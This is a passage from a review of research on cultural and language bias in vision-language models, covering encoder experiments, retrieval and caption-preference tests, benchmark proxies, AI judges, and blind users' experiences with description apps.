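Several controls help to explain the rise. When the replacement state came from an English caption of a different picture, MetaCLIP 2's average fell to 7.7 per cent, so making the state resemble English isn't enough to produce the rise. Random numbers of the same overall size lowered the average to 1.6 per cent. Replacing the state of a word in the middle of the caption, again three layers before the end, raised the average only to 49.6 per cent.

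English isn't essential either. The next table shows MetaCLIP 2's Swahili score with states from different sources, and how well captions from those sources perform alone. For the last row, the team averaged the six well-resourced languages.

| Source of the state | Swahili score after the substitution, per cent | Score of the source captions, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| English | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| French | 78.7 | 84.4 |
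| Six languages averaged | 88.0 | 95.5 |

The Swahili score closely follows the quality of the source, so the substitution may not be repairing the Swahili caption. By this point, the substituted state probably already contains most of the English or French caption, and the last three layers mainly pass it on. When the team made the same substitution near the start of the encoder, the average for the low-resource languages rose by only 1.4 points, to 45.5 per cent.

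The captions also differ in content because people wrote them separately in each language for the same pictures. A substitution therefore brings in whatever the English or French writer chose to mention. The average of six languages may work so well partly because it combines six descriptions of each picture.

In this experiment, the last three layers and the image half worked well when they received a good state, so most of the damage to Swahili captions must happen before those layers.

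#### From the location to a cause

Han and colleagues claim to have located the failure in trained encoders, but not to know why training produced it. Captions in low-resource languages start to diverge from their English counterparts in the first layers, and the divergence tends to be larger for languages with less web data. Across ten languages, the rank correlation between the amount of data and the early divergence was −0.88 in MetaCLIP 2 and −0.64 in SigLIP 2. But languages with little data also tend to have poorer captions and less efficient tokenisation, so the correlation can't separate these possible causes.

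The team also retrained the first three or four layers on a million English captions and their machine translations, without any pictures. The training moved the vectors of each caption and its translations towards their average. The average score for low-resource languages rose from 44.1 to 53.7 per cent in MetaCLIP 2 and from 21.7 to 38.8 per cent in SigLIP 2. Swahili gained 20 points in MetaCLIP 2 and 23 in SigLIP 2. This is more useful evidence than the substitution, because the retrained encoder doesn't need an English caption to work.

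On CVQA, the gain for low-resource languages was only 1.8 points with MetaCLIP 2 and about zero with SigLIP 2, which also lost 3.4 points in the well-resourced languages. Matching a Swahili caption to the right picture is evidently a different skill from answering a question about Kenyan life. The small effect of ANCHOR on the same test also suggests this.

Developers who build a VLM from a dual encoder usually discard the text encoder, so these results don't explain why a VLM misreads an Amharic question. The results could still matter indirectly, because developers who filter training data with an encoder that handles Swahili poorly may discard good Swahili captions.

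### Familiar pictures in place of the right object

Poorly understood text also affects image search. For *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues (2026) collected 11,724 pictures of 138 general concepts, such as trains, food and weddings, from 16 countries. In their test, 3XCM, a model receives a query such as the Thai word for "train" and compares three pictures. One shows a train from another country, one shows something else from Thailand, such as a dance, and one is unrelated to trains or Thailand.

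The table shows how often each type of picture came out on top for five of the ten models.

| Model | Right object, per cent | Wrong object, query language's culture | Wrong object, unrelated culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 51.2 | 40.8 | 8.0 |
| CN-CLIP L/14 | 56.4 | 31.7 | 12.0 |
| XLM-R-L/14 | 85.5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| GME-Qwen2-7B | 84.6 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Jina-E-v4 | 87.6 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

CLIP, trained mainly on English, was five times as likely to rank the culturally matching picture first as it was to rank the unrelated one first. It could barely read many of the queries, but it seems to have learned to associate Thai script with Thai pictures. CN-CLIP, a version trained on Chinese data, did better in Chinese and in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

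Saengsukhiran and colleagues measure the bias by dividing the second column by the first, which gives 0.08 for both XLM-R-L/14 and Jina-E-v4. Comparing the two kinds of error is more informative, because a model with no cultural bias should choose the two wrong pictures about equally often, as XLM-R-L/14 does. GME-Qwen2-7B makes about as many errors in total, but nearly three quarters of them favour the query language's culture.

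The team attributes the bias to weak understanding of the text. XLM-R-L/14 did well in most languages but poorly in Yoruba, which was missing from the data used to align its text encoder with other languages. Across languages, the bias correlated at 0.68 with how far a language's text vectors were from those of the other languages. Together with the Yoruba result, this correlation makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish the cause.

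In a harder version, the query also named a country, such as "Japanese train" in Thai, and the model compared six pictures. GME-Qwen2-7B chose a Japanese train 59.8 per cent of the time. It chose a Thai train about twice as often as one from an unrelated country (20.8 against 10.8 per cent). For XLM-R-L/14, those last two rates were almost equal, at 7.2 and 6.9 per cent.

This pull is towards the culture of the query language, the opposite of falling back on a Western meaning. It was weakest in the models that learned to give a text in another language nearly the same vector as its English translation. Aligning other languages closely with English can therefore reduce one kind of cultural error.

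It might increase another kind of bias that 3XCM can't detect. For an Amharic query about a wedding, the main test leaves out pictures of Ethiopian weddings because they would match both the object and the culture, so a model that always ranked American weddings above Ethiopian ones could still get a perfect score.

### Wrong captions that win because they are in English

In *MultiInpaintCOCO*, Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) tested whether the language of a caption can outweigh its content. They used 953 pairs of pictures that differ in one edited detail, for example a man feeding an elephant in one and a giraffe in the other. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions into 13 languages. In the main experiment on language preference, they gave the model one picture with a correct caption in one language and an incorrect caption in another.

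If language made no difference, mistakes would be equally common in both directions. The team therefore subtracted one kind of mistake from the other:

advantage of English = wrong English captions chosen − wrong captions in the other language chosen

On average, the 12 models made fewer mistakes in English than in any other language. The gap was largest for Azerbaijani, with 24 more mistakes per 100 samples than English, followed by Slovak with 15 more and Czech with 13 more. For Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, the gap was only five.

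Part of this advantage may arise because the models read some other languages poorly. A model that can't understand the Azerbaijani caption can reasonably choose an English caption that is wrong by only one word. Manea and colleagues argue that models are also biased towards English itself. They compare Gemma 3, which favoured English most, with Qwen3-VL, which hardly favoured it, and describe the two as similarly accurate. But on the strictest single-language test Gemma 3 averaged 55.1 per cent and Qwen3-VL 67.2 per cent, so the two were less closely matched than that description suggests.

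Gemma's scores in individual languages are stronger evidence. On the same test it scored 56.9 per cent in English, 58.7 in Greek and 59.4 in Ukrainian, yet it chose wrong English captions over correct Greek and Ukrainian ones more often than the reverse. Better reading of English can't easily explain this preference.

The models that write text were given instructions in English, which might have encouraged the preference for English, but French instructions produced much the same pattern. The difficulty of the picture mattered more. As in 3XCM, language had more influence when the model had trouble telling which option was right. When the wrong caption described an entirely different picture, models made few mistakes in any language. Mistakes in favour of English were especially common when the captions differed only in "small" and "tiny", and they almost disappeared when the animals were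 clearly different.

The pictures come from COCO and mostly show North American scenes, so the test measures a preference for English text but cannot show whether a model reads an Ethiopian picture by Western conventions.

### Do English stereotypes carry over?

If languages share internal representations, stereotypes from English text might affect answers in other languages too. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, looked for this in three multilingual versions of CLIP. They used portraits of people of different genders and ethnic groups and descriptions in ten languages, such as "a photo of a trustworthy person". For each group, they calculated the average similarity between its portraits and a description. If the averages for two groups are a and b, the skew is the larger of

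|a − b| ÷ b and |b − a| ÷ a

A skew of zero means that the model associates the description equally with both groups.

Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that NLLB-CLIP, which uses one text encoder for all languages, carries English gender stereotypes into Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, languages without grammatical gender. Their main evidence is an average skew of 3.11 between men and women for descriptions of criminals in those languages, compared with 0.06 for M-CLIP, another of the three models they studied.

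The detailed results don't support those figures. For the same three languages, the published values for NLLB-CLIP average 0.32 on one set of portraits and 0.28 on the other. The values for M-CLIP average 0.51 and 0.13, so M-CLIP is more biased than NLLB-CLIP on the first set. A skew of 2.58 for NLLB-CLIP in English is also described inconsistently, as a link between gender and crime in the text, between gender and power or status in one table, and between race and crime in another.

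Even if the numbers were consistent, the method couldn't show that a stereotype came from English. The skew measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so if an English description fit men better and its Turkish translation fit women better, both would count as bias. Evidence of transfer would require the same groups to have the same associations in both languages, and preferably an experiment in which changing the English data also changed the Turkish results. According to the detailed values, NLLB-CLIP's skew for gender and crime in English is only 0.07 and 0.12, so there is little bias to transfer.

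### From English words to Western meanings

A model can use English internally without adopting a Western interpretation. English text includes many articles about the Ethiopian coffee ceremony, so a model could translate an Amharic question into English internally and still explain the ceremony's three rounds correctly. Translating might even help, since Anugraha and colleagues found that models made better use of a caption in English than of the same caption in a low-resource language. A model could also process a question entirely in Amharic and still describe the ceremony as an ordinary coffee break, if it had learned its Amharic from translated Western examples.

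Only Ananthram and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 directly links a model's internal use of English to how it reads images. The model whose internal words were mostly English also leaned further towards English speakers' readings of paintings, but the team didn't alter the models' internal states to see whether their readings changed.

Han and colleagues altered internal states, but in an encoder that only matches captions with pictures. A similar experiment on a VLM could shift the hidden states in the middle layers towards or away from English, while keeping the photograph of the coffee ceremony and the Amharic question the same. If the shift towards English made the model more likely to say that the guest may leave after her first cup, English-centred processing would be a cause of the Western reading. If it only made the reply clearer or more garbled, the problem would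 be how well the model processes Amharic.

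## How far the tests can be trusted, and what is known from real use

Even a perfect experiment on a model's hidden states would need a cultural test to measure its result. Most of these tests use country or language as a proxy for culture, and many use another model to score the answers. A low score also doesn't show whether anyone using a VLM has been harmed.

### A country or a language in place of a culture

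*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on the cultural abilities of language systems, counts how often researchers rely on such proxies. The main proxy was language in 72.8 per cent of the papers, a country or region in 22.2 per cent, and something else in 5 per cent. Among papers that compare at most ten groups by language, over half include English and about a third include Chinese.

A language label such as "Spanish" can hide differences between countries. CVQA has Spanish questions from several countries, and *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) pooled them into one "Spanish" group to study the effect of grouping. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of the questions from Spain correctly and 50 per cent of an equal number from Ecuador. The pooled score would be 65 per cent, which understates the model's accuracy on questions from Spain and overstates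 it on those from Ecuador.

A test's language label can also be broader than its data. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs can detect hateful memes in six languages. Their Spanish memes come from a collection of Mexican Spanish, with abuse that draws on machismo and class, so the Spanish score covers only Mexican memes.

A country label can also group different cultures together. Someone who asks in Amharic what to cook for the holiday may be an Orthodox Christian about to end a fast or a Muslim preparing for Eid, and the label "Ethiopian" covers both. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examine 20 cultural benchmarks, most of them text-only. They criticise treating countries as cultures, treating individual annotators as representatives of a whole culture, and recruiting through platforms that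 favour Western, urban people. MC-SIGNS, the test of gestures, has several of these problems, because a few people recruited online judged each case and could come from a neighbouring country.

Researchers who use proxies can reasonably argue that they have to sample people and pictures somehow. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 studies, calls the approach practically useful for showing how poorly models represent non-Western practices. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating proxies as partial evidence about a culture. Proxies can support a claim that a model does worse on photographs from Ethiopia than on photographs from Britain, which a developer can act on without a theory of culture, but they can't support a claim that the model understands Ethiopian culture. Test makers could easily make proxies more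 informative by recording each contributor's region, religion and age, and by publishing the spread of scores within a country as well as the average.

### Questions that go beyond the name of a thing

Better sampling won't help much if the questions only ask what things are called. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) review 35 papers on images and culture and argue that most tests go no further than naming things. They draw on cultural studies, semiotics (the study of signs) and visual studies (the study of how pictures acquire meaning).

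Yadav and colleagues' main example is a CVQA photograph of a Filipino rice cake. The existing questions are about its name and when people usually sell it. They would also ask whether people eat the things on the plate together, whether the food has religious significance, who usually prepares or eats it, and whether it comes from a home kitchen, a street stall or a factory.

They would also have people from the culture define what a picture should show and how to judge an answer, instead of having them check a list drawn up by outsiders. Scoring would follow three levels of understanding described by the art historian Erwin Panofsky. In the Ethiopian living room, the first level is the clay pot and the cut grass, the second is the coffee ceremony, and the third is what staying for the last cup means between host and guest. Most published scores mix these levels. The test would also include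 pictures from different periods, since a model might describe a custom of the 1950s as if people still followed it.

One of their proposed test items gives a model two captions for a white dove, one describing a bird in flight and one mentioning a symbol of peace at a rally. The model has to choose the caption that conveys the cultural meaning. It could pick the second without looking at the picture, just as it could answer the CultureVLM question about Peking opera. A better version would show similar birds at a rally and in a farmyard and require the right caption for each, much as NormViz does with its pairs of images.

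The proposals remain untested, and some of the new questions have no single right answer. For example, some Filipino families may make the rice cake at home and others may buy it. A test could accept any answer that a sizeable share of people from the culture would give, but the marker, often another model, would then need information about what those people think.

### Whose judgement an automated judge copies

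AI judges marked the replies in several of the tests described so far, including CROSS. Researchers usually check such a judge by measuring how closely it agrees with people. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the level of agreement can depend on which people they ask.

The VOIR DIRE test has 626 items, half with pictures of American food, fashion or architecture and half with matching pictures from mainland China. Each item comes with a question of taste or judgement, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Convenience-store food is a typical subject because Americans tend to associate it with low quality, while people in mainland China tend to associate it with fresh, reliable meals. Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators rated every item.

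The American and Chinese raters each agreed well among themselves. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. The groups hardly disagreed about which culture a picture showed, so the difference lay in how they valued it.

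A single agreement score fails when the groups' ratings differ. Suppose American raters give a convenience-store meal an average of 2, Chinese raters give it an average of 4, and the combined average is 3. A judge that answers 3 agrees perfectly with the combined average but with neither group. A judge that copies the Americans and one that copies the Chinese are both off by one point, so they get the same score. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement with each group separately.

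They did this for three models from American companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL Flash). The table shows the average distance between the models' ratings and each group's, in points on the five-point scale.

| Pictures | Distance from American ratings | Distance from Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
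| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

One error was that the models gave too few low ratings. Only 6 to 16 per cent of each model's ratings were 1 or 2. Even for the 213 items that Americans rated 2 or lower on average, the models gave ratings that low only 10 to 24 per cent of the time.

Lee and colleagues identify a second error, in which models default to one culture's norms. When told to answer as an American, five of the six models still rated the Chinese pictures more like the Chinese annotators than the American ones. Showing the models five rated examples strengthened this tendency, even when Americans had supplied the ratings. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

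The evidence for a separate second error is weaker than for the first. Even with the most effective American prompts, the models gave low ratings to only 22 to 27 per cent of the items that Americans disliked, so the remaining lean could come from the same reluctance to give low ratings. The ratings of the American pictures also fit this explanation. Americans rated these pictures 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while the Chinese annotators rated them 0.85 points lower. Since the two groups differed by an average of 2.16 points on the Chinese pictures, the Americans must have rated the American pictures at least 0.89 points higher than the Chinese annotators did (2.20 + 0.85 − 2.16). The models were closer to the American ratings on the American pictures and to the Chinese ratings elsewhere. In both cases they were closer to the more generous group, as would be expected if they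 avoided low ratings without favouring either culture.

The results come from ten annotators, all familiar with both cultures, and from computer-generated pictures, although a check with 30 pairs of real photographs showed the same pattern more weakly. They also concern matters of taste. This kind of error is less likely when a judge only has to compare the name of a dish with a known answer, as in the open-ended part of Afri-MCQA. It matters more when a judge rates tact or quality, because a lenient judge could pass a reply that would offend the people it is about.

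### Exam questions that stay American in translation

A translated test can keep the cultural assumptions of the original. The clearest evidence comes from a text-only test, MMLU, a collection of English exam questions in 57 subjects that developers often translate to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject, and mark those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect.

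They marked 28 per cent of the questions. Western cultures accounted for 86.5 per cent of the culture labels and African cultures for 1.1 per cent, while 84.9 per cent of the region labels were for North America or Europe. The questions on moral scenarios must even be answered by the moral standards of the United States. A flawless Amharic translation of them would still test knowledge of what Americans consider wrong, so a developer could raise a model's Amharic score by training it on more material about the United States.

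Of the 28 per cent of sampled questions that were marked, more than half require only geographical knowledge. About 45 per cent require cultural knowledge, alone or with something else, which is roughly an eighth of the whole sample (0.28 × 0.45). The introduction to *Global MMLU* therefore overstates the share when it describes the whole 28 per cent as being about Western culture. The sample also gives every subject equal weight, so the share in the full test may differ.

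Singh, Romanou and colleagues then ranked 14 language models on the whole sample and on each part of it. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 places changed on the marked questions alone and 3.4 on the unmarked ones alone. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the unmarked questions make up 72 per cent of the sample and so tend to produce a ranking similar to that of the whole. Still, the choice of questions clearly affects which model looks best.

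Makers of picture tests could follow the text-only *Global MMLU* by marking the questions that need local knowledge and publishing a separate score for them. A model's skill at counting cups in Amharic would then not be mistaken for an understanding of the coffee ceremony.

### What blind and low-vision users have met

Blind and low-vision people have much to lose when a model misreads a picture, because they often can't check the description themselves. *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 60 people with visual impairments about cultural information in image descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated its helpfulness at 4.1 and its importance at 3.9. They also tended to prefer short descriptions, so a paragraph of background on every picture would not suit many of them.

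The team then tested six models on 324 photographs taken by blind people, which annotators had linked to 60 cultures. In a sample of 100, raters judged the captions by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate more than 90 per cent of the time, though they preferred captions in which people had included the cultural details. The models confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes. That mistake could cost a blind shopper money, but the study did not involve any shoppers.

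Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested 20 pictures on Be My Eyes, an app that offers descriptions by a GPT-4 model. For a picture of sambar, a South Indian stew of lentils and vegetables, the app returned a description of a soup with vegetables and "possibly meats". A vegetarian might refuse the dish based on that description, but the harm is hypothetical because here too the researchers supplied the picture.

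The best source on errors that users met themselves is *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 26 blind people in the United States in 2023. One, whose first language is Khmer, had a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian tradition. The app Seeing AI described the crowned woman as an animal. Another tried to read a Quran with Arabic and English side by side, but the Arabic caused the app to miss the English as well. A third couldn't identify products from a Mexican shop because the app didn't recognise their barcodes.

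Participants described these documented failures as frustrating and unfair, but they aren't good evidence about VLMs. All 26 participants used Seeing AI, which then relied on older methods of recognising text and objects, and only seven used Be My AI, the GPT-4 feature of Be My Eyes. A missing barcode is a gap in a product database and doesn't involve interpreting an image.

A study in India has similar limits. For *Exploring the Experiences of Individuals Who are Blind or Low-Vision* (2025), Gesu India, Simon Robinson and colleagues asked seven people to keep a week-long diary of their use of object-recognition apps. The participants judged 41 of their 67 attempts unsuccessful. They said the apps did worse with things particular to India, though one participant was pleased that an app recognised poha, a dish of flattened rice.

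The 41 failures should not be read as cultural errors. Most of the objects were ordinary things such as keys, earphones and water bottles. Participants sent 33 screenshots of failed attempts, and only 14 were clear and showed the whole object. India and colleagues (2026) later noted that systems trained on sighted people's pictures often do worse for blind users. An app could therefore fail on an Indian kitchen tool because of the tool's unfamiliar shape, the camera angle or both.

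Descriptions were often poor regardless of culture. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) cites an earlier diary study by the same team, in which only 101 of 316 descriptions matched what a person would have said. Because general errors are so common, showing that culture adds to them requires a deliberate comparison.

*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) comes closer to the question, because its 14 participants all used Be My AI. The researchers drew on interviews and the app's descriptions, and found that it misread social situations, styles and people's identities. Such errors matter in daily life and could well vary with culture, but the study wasn't designed to compare cultures.

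### Moderation, travel and teaching

Content moderation could affect many more people. A common method translates posts into English and then checks them for hate. When Wang, Ren and colleagues translated meme captions with Google Translate, every model they tested got worse at detecting hate. In one harmless Arabic meme about a couple's quarrel, someone complains, in effect, that a partner has put them off dating. The literal English translation was "You made me hate girls", which a model flagged as hate speech. Translations of Bengali captions often lost their sarcasm, which could let hateful memes go undetected.

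The team attributes the false alarm to safety rules learned in English, and more broadly finds that models converge on Western norms. The scores alone don't establish that, because part of the drop in performance comes from translation itself. Detection was best in the original language throughout, and captions translated out of English also lost accuracy. The team also left any text inside the image untranslated, so a translated example could contain two languages where the original had one.

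Keeping everything in the local language does not always help either. GPT-4o mini's average F1 score fell from 0.62 to 0.55 when the instructions were in the language of the meme instead of English. With one example for each category, chosen by native speakers, the score rose to 0.66.

These results make wrongful removals and missed abuse plausible, and Wang, Ren and colleagues warn of both. But they used public collections of memes rather than examining a working platform, and they documented no case of a person losing a post or suffering abuse that a VLM had failed to detect.

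There is even less evidence for travel and teaching. A tourist could act on the kind of bad advice about gestures that GPT-4o gave in MC-SIGNS, and a pupil could learn from a VLM that a Chinese torch festival is Guy Fawkes Night. Both harms are easy to infer from the test results, but no published study seems to document either one.

The small number of documented cases is weak evidence that harm is rare. The owner of the Apsara T-shirt caught the mistake only because none of their shirts had an animal on it. Someone in an unfamiliar room has no such check and may never learn that a description was wrong, so interviews will miss the errors that mislead people most. Be My Eyes also connects users with sighted volunteers, who could help find these errors. With users' consent, volunteers from the same community as the user could review a random sample of the AI descriptions and record any cultural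 mistakes and what the user did next.
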